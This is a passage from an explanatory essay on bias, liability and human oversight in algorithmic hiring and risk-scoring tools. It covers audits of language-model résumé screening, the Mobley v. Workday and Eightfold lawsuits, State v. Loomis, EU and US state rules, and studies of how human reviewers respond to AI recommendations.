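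The four-fifths rule is part of federal guidelines from 1978 that the government is now dismantling. In June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) that the guidelines are unconstitutional because they pressure employers to choose people by race. The opinion would also make the second step of the test much easier for employers. In December, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, approved a final rule rescinding the guidelines, according to SHRM's *EEOC Rescinds Longstanding Employee Selection Guidelines* (2026). The National Law Review had reported that the EEOC expected the change to take effect in January 2027 and not to affect other agencies' use of the guidelines. Even without the guidelines, people can sue over unintentional disparities, as Daily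 Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) points out, so employers still have a reason to calculate the ratio.

They need to calculate it from their own applicants. A vendor may combine the results of all its customers, as in this invented example.

| | Men selected | Women selected | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large employer | 1,200 of 4,000 (30%) | 1,200 of 4,000 (30%) | 1.00 |
| Small employer | 150 of 500 (30%) | 75 of 500 (15%) | 0.50 |
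| Vendor's combined figure | 1,350 of 4,500 (30%) | 1,275 of 4,500 (28%) | 0.94 |

The vendor can truthfully advertise the combined ratio of 0.94 to the small employer, whose own ratio is 0.50. The same software can give such different results because the two employers have different applicants, criteria and cut-offs. Title VII concerns the effects of an employer's own practices, so the combined ratio is a weak defense.

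### An algorithm that tries unfamiliar applicants

An employer with a low ratio may be able to raise it without accepting weaker candidates. Li, Raymond and Bergman (2020), in *Hiring as Exploration*, found evidence for this in the records of a Fortune 500 company hiring for consulting, financial analysis and data science jobs. They compared the company's résumé screeners with two algorithms that chose whom to interview.

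The first algorithm used standard machine learning. It estimated each applicant's chance of being hired if interviewed, and picked those with the highest estimates. The second, an exploring algorithm, also considered how uncertain each estimate was, and picked the applicants whose chance could plausibly be highest. Suppose an applicant with a common background has an estimated chance of 30%, with a plausible range from 27% to 33%. Another applicant, with a background rare in the data, has an estimate of 25% and a range from 10% to 40%. The standard algorithm picks the first applicant, while the exploring algorithm picks the second, because 40% is higher than 33%, and then learns from the result. If applicants like the second keep failing their interviews, the range narrows and the exploring algorithm stops choosing them.

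| | Human screeners | Standard algorithm | Exploring algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black or Hispanic share of those chosen for interview | 9.4% | 4.2% | 24.3% |
| Estimated share of those chosen who would be hired | 10% | 32% | 27% |

Both algorithms chose people who were far more likely to be hired than the screeners' picks, and both chose more women. But the standard algorithm cut the share of Black and Hispanic interviewees by more than half, while the exploring algorithm more than doubled it. Even when the economists removed race, ethnicity and gender from the data, the exploring algorithm chose more Black and Hispanic applicants than the screeners had.

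The exploring algorithm would have produced about five fewer hires per 100 interviews than the standard one, though what it learned might improve later choices. It also helps whichever groups are rare in the data, so at another company those might be older applicants or people without degrees.

These are estimates from past records, and no applicant got an interview because of either algorithm. Li and colleagues estimated the missing outcomes from interviewed applicants with similar résumés. They also used the company's random assignment of résumés to screeners. People chosen by strict screeners did no better than people chosen by lenient ones, which suggests that the screeners weren't spotting merits that the data left out. "Hired" still means that the company's own interviewers liked the person. Only a small group had job performance ratings, and in that group the algorithms' scores looked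 somewhat better than a model of the screeners' choices.

### Testing language models with invented names

A company that screens résumés with a language model usually doesn't train the model on the company's own records, so most of the model's biases come from its developer. Researchers look for these biases by giving a model identical résumés under different names.

An and colleagues tested five models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B, Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo) with about 361,000 invented résumés. Their summary for VoxDev, *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025), reports that all five gave women higher scores than equally qualified men, and most gave Black men lower scores than white men. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored Black women 0.38 points higher than white men on a 100-point scale, white women 0.22 points higher and Black men 0.30 points lower.

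Differences that small still affect people near a cut-off. If an employer advanced everyone who scored at least 80 points, about 35% of applicants, Black men's chances would fall by 1.4 percentage points and Black women's would rise by 1.7. About 34% of Black men and 37% of Black women would then advance, a ratio of 0.92, so the employer would easily pass the four-fifths rule even though the model gives some people lower scores because of their names.

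Other audits found different patterns in who benefits. In *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, Wilson and Caliskan tested three embedding models in 2024 (E5-Mistral, GritLM and SFR-Embedding-Mistral). These models turn a text into a list of numbers instead of writing a score, and software then ranks résumés by how closely their numbers match those of the job description. White names had a significant advantage in 85.1% of the tests and women's names in 11.1%. Black men again did worst. A third audit, by Bloomberg, found that the pattern for OpenAI's models changed with the occupation, and that only retail jobs showed no disadvantaged group.

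In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks tested newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. To make the task more like real screening, they added a company's name, a description of its culture and an instruction to accept only the top 10%. Interview rates then differed by up to 12%, in favor of Black applicants over white ones and women over men. Telling the models not to discriminate, which had worked in simpler tests, did not prevent these differences.

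Realistic details can change the result. A strict cut-off leaves more good candidates competing for few places, so a slight preference can decide between them. A description of company culture may mention diversity, which a model could take as a hint. Wilson and Caliskan got 22.2% more biased results with shorter résumés, where the name makes up a larger share of the text. They also found that changing how they matched names by how common they were could reverse which race was favored.

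So a result from one audit is weak evidence about another model, or even about the same model with another employer's instructions. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier. The disadvantage for Black men is the most convincing of the older findings because it appeared in two quite different kinds of test, but the newer audit suggests the opposite.

Recruiters are biased too. Li and colleagues cite a large experiment in which Kline and colleagues (2022) sent invented applications to big American employers. Applicants with distinctively Black names were about two percentage points less likely to hear back. GPT-3.5 Turbo's penalty for Black men is similar in size, so on this evidence an employer that switched from typical recruiters to that model would have replaced one bias with another.

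### Models that prefer AI-written résumés

Audits that change only the name can't detect a preference for a style of writing. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025), Jiannan Xu, Gujie Li and Jane Yi Jiang compared human-written résumés with versions produced by language models. The models tended to prefer their own versions to those by people or other models, even when the quality was similar. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who had used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist than equally qualified people who had written their own résumés. If 20% of the people who wrote their own made the shortlist, 25% to 32% of those who used the employer's model would.

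When a screening model favors its own writing, it rewards applicants for guessing which model the employer uses, and the most popular model is a good guess. This disadvantages anyone who can't afford that model or prefers to write without help, and the effect on racial or income groups depends on who those people are. Employers can reduce the bias, since simple changes that made it harder for models to recognize their own writing cut it by more than half. They could also have the model compare qualifications extracted from the applications instead of the original prose.

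### One model at many employers

A biased recruiter can shut an applicant out of one company, but if many companies use the same model, its mistakes can shut her out of all of them.

If 10,000 suitable people each apply to the same five employers, and each employer wrongly rejects 20% of them, the average applicant gets one wrongful rejection. The employers can each reject different people, or they can all reject the same 2,000.

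| How the employers' errors are related | Rejected by all five | Accepted by at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 3 | 9,997 |
| Half shared | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| Fully shared | 2,000 | 8,000 |

In the first row, the chance of five wrong rejections is 0.2⁵, or 0.032%. In the middle row, all five employers wrongly reject the same 1,000 people, and their other mistakes are independent. In the last row, all five employers reject exactly the same people.

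Better accuracy doesn't necessarily make up for this. A shared model that wrongly rejected only 5% of suitable people would make a quarter as many mistakes as the independent recruiters, but it would shut 500 people out of all five jobs, while the recruiters would shut out three.

Real cases probably lie between the extremes. Employers that buy the same tool may set different criteria and cut-offs, and human recruiters share some prejudices, so their errors aren't independent either. An employer can't tell whether errors are shared by auditing its own selection rates, because each of the five rejects 20% of suitable applicants in every row of the table. Regulators would need to follow applicants across employers to find out. Lotteries of the kind Jain and colleagues propose would also help.

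A prisoner is in the worst position, because he has only one parole board. If the board uses a score that relies on facts from before his sentence, the same error can also count against him at every hearing.

### What each view does to disparities

Leaving the final decision to people makes it less likely that every employer rejects the same applicant. But it doesn't remove the disparities that recruiters produce themselves, and it does little to protect applicants from a biased AI if recruiters follow the AI's recommendations, as people did in Wilson and colleagues' experiment.

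If AI decides alone, the outcome depends heavily on how developers build it, as the gap between the standard and exploring algorithms shows. A program that imitates biased selectors will repeat their discrimination, as the one at St George's did. An auditor can look for this discrimination by rerunning files with different names. Laqueur and Copus's estimate for parole suggests that a model could sometimes remove disparities that people created.

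Dividing cases between AI and people can introduce a disparity before any person reads a file. Suppose 200 men and 200 women apply for 100 places, and AI accepts 50 men and 10 women. Even if human reviewers split the other 40 places equally, 70 men and 30 women get in, so women are selected at 0.43 times the rate of men. An organization could avoid some of this disparity by limiting how many places AI may fill before people review the remaining applicants. It could also interview unfamiliar applicants because the AI is uncertain about them, as the exploring algorithm did, instead of leaving them in a queue.

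Rules and lotteries don't guarantee equal results either. If 60% of one group and 40% of another meet a minimum standard, a lottery among those who qualify selects the second group at 0.67 times the rate of the first, which fails the four-fifths rule. The lottery adds no bias, but it can't correct a bias in the standard. Similarly, a fixed parole date releases everyone with a given sentence at the same point, so the board can't treat one racial group more harshly than another. But a group that got longer sentences for similar crimes will still spend longer in prison.

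## Who is responsible for a wrong decision

A suitable applicant may miss out on a job because a vendor trained its software badly, because the employer set the cut-off too high, or because a recruiter approved a rejection without reading the file. Often all three contribute. Each party controls only part of the decision, so each can say, sometimes truthfully, that somebody else could have prevented the mistake.

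| Party | What it controls | Whom it can point to |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor | The training data, the model and what the score measures | The employer, which turned the tool on and chose the cut-off |
| Employer, university or parole board | Whether to use the tool, its settings and how long staff get to review each case | The vendor, whose model it can't inspect, or the reviewer who approved the outcome |
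| Reviewer | The decision on one file | The employer, which allowed two minutes for it |

In government, lawmakers may be involved too. Louisiana's lawmakers made a risk score called TIGER decisive in who gets a parole hearing, but they never looked at Calvin Alexander's file. The score's developers could say that they never designed it for that purpose, and the parole board could say that the law kept it from hearing his case.

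Under the Commission for Racial Equality's conclusion about St George's, ignorance of the software is not an excuse, but this conclusion is hard to apply when a vendor won't tell its customers how the software works.

### Moral crumple zones

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator can take the blame, even if they had little control over the system. This protects the technology and the company behind it, much as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside.

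One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room suggested that the valve had closed, but it showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the reactor core melted. Many people blamed the operators, though investigators also found serious faults in the plant's design and in the operators' training.

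Another example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot switched off. The pilots stalled the plane, and all 228 people on board died. Because of automation, the pilots had little practice flying by hand at high altitude, yet they had to take over in an emergency.

A recruiter who has to approve 200 recommendations in a morning is in a similar position, because she is formally responsible for decisions she has no time to make. But Elish's examples are famous accidents that led to public inquiries. Hardly anyone investigates a wrongful rejection, so the recruiter is unlikely to suffer for it. Her approval mainly helps her employer, which can say that a person decided.

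Parole board members are more likely to be blamed, though an official recommendation may partly protect them from it, as Albright suggests it did for Kentucky's judges.

### *Mobley v. Workday* and the agent theory

The main American test of a vendor's responsibility is a lawsuit against Workday, whose recruitment software many large companies use. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through the software and got none of them. In February 2023 he sued Workday but not the employers that had turned him down.

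American job discrimination laws mainly bind employers but also cover their agents. Mobley argues that employers who let Workday's software score or reject applicants have delegated part of their hiring to Workday, which makes it their agent. In 2024, Judge Rita Lin ruled that he could pursue this theory. She rejected his claim that Workday meant to discriminate, which left his claim of disparate impact, the theory that a practice can be illegal because it harms a protected group, even if no one intended the harm.

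The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) restates Lin's reasoning. If an employer uses a spreadsheet to sort applicants by age and refuses to interview anyone above a cut-off, the company that made the spreadsheet isn't the employer's agent, because the spreadsheet only applies the employer's rule. Workday's software, according to the complaint, goes further by "participating in the decision-making process". On this reasoning, a vendor's legal risk grows as its software exercises more judgment. A yes/no question that the employer wrote would be treated like the spreadsheet, but an AI match score probably wouldn't.

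That order, dated May 16, 2025, let other applicants join the age claim as a group called a collective. It covers people who were at least 40, applied through Workday since September 24, 2020, and were scored, sorted, ranked or screened by Workday's AI but not recommended. The AI must also have then either passed the result to the employer or rejected the application automatically.

Workday had argued that it doesn't recommend candidates. Lin pointed to its Candidate Skills Match feature, which compares an application with the job posting and rates the match from "strong" to "low". She thought a "low" rating could count as a refusal to recommend even if the employer made the final decision, so leaving that decision to a person doesn't necessarily protect the vendor.

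The certification was preliminary. At that stage, a judge considers little more than whether the allegations of a common practice are plausible, and the only consequence is that other applicants receive notice of the case. Lin did not find that the software had discriminated against anyone.

### The 2026 rulings

In March 2026, Lin ruled that job applicants, not just employees, can bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age discrimination law. Two federal appeals courts have held the opposite, HR Dive (2026) reports. She later refused to let Workday appeal the point immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. If a higher court agrees with Workday, the federal age claim could fail without a ruling on whether the software was biased.

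On June 22, Lin let claims under California's anti-discrimination law go ahead too. Workday had argued that the law didn't cover applicants who lived and applied for jobs elsewhere, but Lin answered that the company allegedly designs and runs its tools from its California headquarters. As Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, she also rejected the argument that Workday could be liable only if its customers were. Under California law, a vendor that takes on part of an employer's hiring is directly liable for its own conduct, so if the ruling holds, the vendor can't avoid liability by blaming the employer.

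She also allowed a claim that the tools can screen out sick or disabled people through indirect signs such as medical leave. She dismissed a claim of bias against Asian Americans and struck a theory that Workday was liable as an employer for its own hiring, because the plaintiffs hadn't had permission to add either one. The Next Web's *Workday must face California lawsuit over AI hiring bias, judge rules* notes that the ruling decides only which claims the plaintiffs may argue.

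### What each side says

In September, the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify broader classes covering race, sex, age and disability. On November 10, Workday opposed the request and asked her to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Workday says in both filings that it "made none of the decisions" the plaintiffs challenge, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Lin is due to hear both motions on March 9, 2027.

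| Question | Plaintiffs allege | Workday replies | What the court has decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who rejects applicants? | Employers delegate rejections to the software, and some arrived within hours | Recruiters and hiring managers at each employer decide | The plaintiffs may argue that Workday is an agent |
| Is the AI biased? | It learns from employers' existing workforces and copies their biases | It looks only at job qualifications | Nothing yet |
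| Was there a common practice? | The same AI recommendation system affected everyone | Two companies built the three features, and each customer chooses whether and how to use them | Plausible enough in 2025, and now under review |
| Did the AI score these people? | They applied through Workday, and some got automated rejections | For most of the 15,000 there is no evidence that it did | Nothing yet |

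The plaintiffs' strongest evidence so far is Workday's marketing. On its website, Workday said that its software could cut hiring time by "automatically dispositioning" candidates or moving them forward, and advertised AI-driven recommendations. This weakens the claim that Workday only supplies tools to the people who decide, but it doesn't show how employers used the tools or whether the tools were biased.

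Mobley's record of rejections is weaker evidence than it first appears. According to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), the plaintiffs cite a Workday witness who said that employers received over 356 million applications through the software in 2024 and made over 27 million offers. That is about 7.6 offers per 100 applications. If every application had that chance of success, only about one person in 2,700 would get no offers from 100 applications. But applicants differ, and someone with a 1% chance at each job would get no offers 37% of the time. With so many applications, there must be many such people. A shared model that wrongly marked someone down everywhere would produce the same record, so the record doesn't show which explanation is right.

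Workday's best argument has a similar weakness. Workday says the plaintiffs' statements describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at the 112 employers that had turned on one of the disputed features and the nearly 500 that hadn't. This suggests that a rejection through Workday isn't evidence that AI was responsible. But it doesn't show that the AI had no effect, because people joined the case after employers had rejected them. A proper test would include successful applicants and measure whether older applicants do worse relative to younger ones at employers that use the features than at those that don't.

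### Who has the evidence

The plaintiffs have had trouble getting the data for such a test. On May 29, 2026, a magistrate judge ruled that Workday didn't have to hand over its customers' applicant data. The contracts say the customers own that data, according to CDF Labor Law (2026), so it was outside Workday's control. Yet when the plaintiffs demanded data from other companies, some told them to ask Workday, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data*.

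Workday now argues that the plaintiffs' expert didn't analyze age and gave no opinion on what caused the rejections. The expert couldn't have analyzed age directly, because the data the plaintiffs obtained don't include it, though Lin had suggested in 2025 that graduation years could help identify older applicants. The plaintiffs still have to prove their case, but the missing evidence is a poor guide to whether the tools are fair.

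The magistrate judge also let Workday keep its bias tests secret. Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice, so attorney-client privilege protected the tests. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that Workday tells the public it rigorously tests its products for harm to protected groups. But the judge ruled that mentioning the tests outside the case didn't waive the privilege. Maatman and colleagues advise companies to run such tests under their lawyers' direction. The advice is sensible for a company that expects lawsuits, but if vendors follow it, employers and applicants will have only the vendor's word that a tool passed.

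If Lin breaks up the collective, its members could still sue individually. Few would, since proving disparate impact takes a lot of data and a statistical expert, and one person's damages may not cover the cost. A decision for the plaintiffs would only let them try to prove together that Workday had discriminated.

### *State v. Loomis*

The people in *Mobley* don't know whether they were scored. Eric Loomis knew his score but not how it was calculated. In 2013 he admitted fleeing police and driving a car without its owner's consent, but denied taking part in a drive-by shooting from the car. A Wisconsin judge sentenced him to six years in prison, citing among other reasons a COMPAS report that rated him high-risk. Loomis argued that he couldn't challenge the score's scientific validity because Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, treated the formula as a trade secret.

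In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's Supreme Court upheld Loomis's sentence. The court reasoned that he could check the answers and public records behind the score, and that the judge had other grounds for the sentence. It also limited what judges could use the score for, and required future reports to include written warnings that the formula is secret, that the score describes groups and not individuals, and that nobody had validated it on Wisconsin's population. The warnings also had to state that some studies had questioned whether the score rated minority offenders fairly, and that it wasn't designed for sentencing.

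The warnings are accurate but of little use to a judge, because she can't tell from them whether the score in front of her is too high or too low, or by how much. Loomis's right to check the inputs was more useful, but only for finding some mistakes. He could have spotted a conviction that wasn't his, but not a formula that gave too much weight to an early arrest.

### The right to an explanation in Europe

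In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case that began when an Austrian phone company refused somebody a contract costing €10 a month, based on an automated credit check that Dun & Bradstreet wouldn't fully explain. The court held that people subject to automated decisions under the GDPR are entitled to learn, in terms they can understand, which of their data the company used and how. A complicated formula isn't enough, but the company might explain how different data would have changed the result. If it claims a trade secret, it must show the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person can see.

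This would have helped Loomis more than the Wisconsin warnings did, because he could have learned which facts led to his high-risk rating. It also suits language models, whose workings even their developers can't fully describe. An employer can change one fact in an application, rerun it several times and tell the applicant whether the result changes. That is better evidence than the model's own explanation, which may be plausible but wrong. The right covers only decisions that the law treats as solely automated, though since the SCHUFA ruling these can include a score that someone else relies on heavily.

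### The case against Eightfold

Americans already have a right to see and correct some of the reports that employers use. The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 covers credit reports and other reports on a person's character or reputation that companies sell to employers, including those from firms that run background checks. Before an employer rejects somebody because of such a report, it must give them a copy and a description of their rights.

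In January 2026, two job seekers, Kistler and Bhaumik, sued Eightfold, a company that scores applicants from 0 to 5 on their "likelihood of success". Their *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act* alleges that Eightfold collects information applicants never supplied, such as social media profiles and location data. It also alleges that employers often discard low-scoring applications unread, and that applicants can't see or correct Eightfold's reports on them. If the allegations are true and the Act covers these reports, Eightfold and its customers have been breaking it.

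In April, Eightfold asked the court to dismiss the case. It argues that the Act doesn't cover software that analyzes information applicants provide for an employer's internal use, according to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026). A good deal therefore depends on where the data come from, because a company that gathers facts about people from around the internet looks like a background-check firm, while one that only processes the employer's own files looks more like a software supplier. The complaint cites 2024 guidance from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau that supports the plaintiffs, but the bureau withdrew it in 2025.

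The plaintiffs don't have to prove discrimination, so they avoid the statistical problems in *Mobley*. Winning would give applicants a more modest benefit, the chance to correct factual errors. That would have helped Catherine Taylor, whom a background check wrongly flagged, but it would do little for an applicant scored unfairly on accurate facts.

### New York City's audit law

New York City tried to make bias in automated hiring tools public before anyone had to sue. Since July 2023, its Local Law 144 has required employers that use these tools to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary of it, and tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

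The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Under the city's rules, a tool counts only if its output is the sole factor in the decision, outweighs every other factor or is used to overrule a conclusion reached from other evidence. An employer whose recruiters look at a score alongside the résumé can decide that the law doesn't apply. The ICO's experience in Britain suggests that many employers would misjudge how much their recruiters decide.

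For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers may have been breaking the law, or they may have had no automated hiring tool, or one they thought was exempt. Wright and colleagues chose the title because an outsider can't tell which.

The published audits probably also overrepresent good results, since an employer with bad results has a reason to decide that its tool is exempt. An employer that does publish a poor selection ratio can keep using the tool, because the law doesn't require a particular result. The audits cover sex, race and ethnicity, but not age or disability, so they wouldn't have tested Mobley's age claim.

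An audit published by the state comptroller in December 2025 found the city's enforcement ineffective. The city's consumer protection department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies. The department had relied mainly on complaints, but applicants who don't know that a tool scored them can't complain about it. Mills (2026) notes in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* that some complaints also went to the wrong place.

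*AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) reports that the department has since started investigating without waiting for complaints and has issued its first fines, but doesn't give the number. Each day of illegal use can count as a separate violation, with a fine of up to $500 for the first and $1,500 for each later one. Thirty days of illegal use would cost at most $44,000, which a big company could easily afford.

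### California's list of high-risk systems

California requires state agencies to report the high-risk automated systems they use, including systems that help people make decisions. In 2025 they reported none, although the state's prison department had used COMPAS for years. In 2026 they reported six, including some that the state had failed to report the year before, according to Johnson (2026) in *California admits using high-risk AI*.

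The rise from zero to six is therefore partly due to better reporting and doesn't measure the growth of AI in government. It also shows that an inventory is of little use if nobody checks it. California's law has a broader definition than New York City's, but both let the organization decide whether its own tool meets the definition.

### State rules and federal preemption

Several states have now changed their discrimination laws to deal with AI directly.

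| State | What the rule does | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California | Applies employment discrimination rules to automated systems, covers vendors that act as agents and makes employers keep records for four years | In force since October 2025 |
| Illinois | Bans AI in employment decisions if it has a discriminatory effect, and requires notice | In force since January 2026 |
| Connecticut | Stops employers from using AI as a defense to a discrimination claim | In force since October 2026, with fuller notice duties from October 2027 |
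| Colorado | Replaced the state's 2024 AI Act with a new law, SB 26-189 | Signed on May 14, 2026 |

Connecticut deals most directly with blame. An employer there can't defend itself by saying the software made the decision. Mills reports that the state's civil rights commission may consider evidence of bias testing but doesn't have to. An employer that wanted credit for its tests would have to show the results, so it probably couldn't keep them secret as Workday did. That gives employers a reason to run tests they are willing to publish.

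Colorado's position is less clear. The 2024 Act would have required employers to take "reasonable care" to prevent discrimination by high-risk AI. In March 2026, HR Dive reported that the Act was expected to take effect at the end of June, but the new law, SB 26-189, replaced it first. Mills describes reasonable care as the current standard, but the same article says the 2024 Act took effect in February, which can't be right if it was still pending in March. Employers in Colorado should rely on the text of SB 26-189 rather than on the article.

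In California, privacy rules due to apply from January 2027 will add a right to notice and to some information about how automated hiring decisions work. They cover only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, so employers will have the same incentive as in New York City to say that a person decides. A California bill, SB 947, passed the legislature in August 2026, but it concerns firing and discipline, not hiring.

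The federal government has moved the other way on disparate impact. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission supported Mobley early in the case, citing AI guidance that it later deleted, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025). An April 2025 executive order then told agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority, and in June 2026 the Justice Department attacked the commission's guidelines. In September, 14 state attorneys general replied that disparate-impact claims remain valid under federal law and their own. Private plaintiffs like Mobley have lost the support of an agency that can investigate employers.

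No federal law overrides the state rules on AI in hiring. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The order can't repeal a state law, so employers have to follow these rules unless Congress overrides them or a court blocks them.

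## How to design review, audit and appeal

Many laws on automated decisions apply less strictly, or not at all, when a person makes the final decision. That makes sense only if the person can catch the software's mistakes. The evidence that people can do this is weak, but some ways of working give them a better chance than others.

### Green's case against human oversight

Green examined 41 laws, guidelines and other documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by software, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. He thinks all three approaches fail. An agency can get around a ban on solely automated decisions by having someone click "approve". Discretion helps only if officials override the right recommendations, and most studies find they tend to override the wrong ones. Under policies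 that call for meaningful involvement, officials are supposed to understand the tool and weigh other evidence. But explanations can make people trust bad advice more, and automation bias persists even after training and instructions to check the output.

Agencies often adopt software because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to check its predictions. Green points out that judging a prediction can be harder than making one.

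Green also argues that oversight policies make poor tools look acceptable. Austria's employment service praised the objectivity and precision of an algorithm that informs decisions about help for job seekers. When people criticized it, the service described it as only a "second opinion" that staff would review. In *Loomis*, Wisconsin's Supreme Court upheld a defendant's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same sentence without the risk score. Green finds this circular, since a score can't improve sentencing unless it changes some sentences.

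Green doesn't want software to run unsupervised. Under his proposal, an agency would have to publish a written case for a tool before using it, including experiments showing that people make better decisions with it. The experiments would start with members of the public and move on to the officials who would use the tool. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the tool, and the agency would keep monitoring how often officials override it. If the tool needed frequent overrides because it was unreliable, the agency would have to improve it or drop it.

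Later research on bail supports his pessimism, since nine in ten judges who overrode an algorithm did worse than the algorithm. But the other tenth did better, and most of these studies tested people under ordinary working conditions. Green calls it an open empirical question whether better conditions would help.

### A trial in which an algorithm helped

In *Better Together? A Field Experiment on Human-Algorithm Interaction in Child Protection*, Grimon and Mills (2026) tested an algorithm on live cases in a Colorado county. Teams of about five social workers there decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. The algorithm used past records to estimate the chance that a child would enter foster care within two years, and gave a score from 1 to 20. It did not use any information about the new allegation.

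For 17 months from November 2020, the economists randomly assigned whether each family's score was available, in a trial covering 4,681 children. A team heard the whole allegation read aloud, could then look up the score if it was available, and discussed the case until everyone agreed. Teams didn't have to use the score, but they consulted it in at least 73% of the cases where they could.

| Outcome | Without the score | Change with the score |
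|---|---|---|
| Later hospital admissions for injury, per child | 0.166 | −0.034 (21% fewer) |
| Children in the worst 1% for hospital visits linked to maltreatment | 1.5% | −0.9 points (60% fewer) |
| Investigated children on whom investigators found an injury | 6.0% | +5.1 points |

The overall number of investigations didn't rise, so the teams seem to have chosen better cases. The well-known 21% fall in injuries is less certain than the general result. It was significant only at the 10% level, while the fall in an index of six kinds of hospital visit just met the usual 5% standard. The drop in the worst cases was clearer statistically, but the economists hadn't planned that comparison in advance.

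Surprisingly, the teams didn't investigate more of the children with high scores. Grimon and Mills think the score saved workers the effort of piecing together a family's history, which let them concentrate on the new allegation. The teams' notes fit this explanation, since they mentioned siblings, custody and recent changes in the family more often when the score was available. Nearly all the benefit came in complicated cases, such as those where the notes showed uncertainty.

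This is good evidence that people can use an algorithm well, but the teams weren't really supervising it. They had information it lacked and used its score as background to that information. The economists also estimated how the algorithm would have done alone, under assumptions that favored it. The teams with the score did slightly better under realistic assumptions, though the difference wasn't statistically significant.

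### Whether overseers stop discrimination

Researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre studied overseers who had no such advantage. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) asked 1,411 hiring and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose one applicant from each of 12 pairs for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums or decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals' pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done.

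A third of the professionals worked alone. Another third saw recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. The rest saw recommendations from a "generic" AI that strongly favored men and, to a lesser extent, Germans, and the researchers told this group that relying on the AI could lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed the two AIs equally often, but neither very closely. Even when the AI rated one applicant two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the advice, but they still followed it enough to adopt the generic AI's bias. Professionals working alone slightly favored women. The fair AI removed that preference, while the generic one turned it into a preference for men and also led people to choose fewer Italians.

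EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission's own summary of the study, concludes that human oversight alone isn't enough to prevent discrimination. A fair AI isn't enough either, since it didn't reduce bias by nationality. In follow-up interviews, 13 of the professionals said they put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI.

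The main difference from the Colorado trial is probably that the social workers had heard the new allegation, while the professionals saw the same facts about each applicant as the AI did. When the professionals departed from its advice, they had little basis for doing so except their own preferences. A reviewer therefore needs evidence that the software lacks, such as an interview or an original document.

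### Safeguards for each decision

An employer can have reviewers record their own score before they see the AI's. Reviewers then have to form an opinion, and the employer can measure how often the AI changes it. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested this and two other ways of making people think first, a 30-second wait and a button that revealed the advice on request. Participants had to find the ingredient highest in carbohydrates in pictures of meals, with help from a simulated AI that was right 75% of the time. When the AI was wrong, people shown its advice from the start followed it 64% of the time, compared with 48% across the three slower designs. Accuracy on those pictures was 8% with advice from the start and 27% with the slower designs, but people with no AI got 49% right. The slower designs removed only part of the harm, and the study found no clear difference between recording an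 answer first and the other two.

People may also stick to their first answer. In a small analysis of 27 people in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), those who were more confident in their first answer were less likely to switch to the AI's, whether or not the AI was right. The evaluators in Ghana who ignored GPT-4's grades had also entered their own first. Recording a score first is therefore most useful where reviewers have information of their own, and it could make decisions worse where the AI is more accurate. It may add little time. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), 19 veterinary radiologists took no longer when they had to decide provisionally before seeing the AI's findings. But a recruiter who had been approving scores without opening the files would take much longer.

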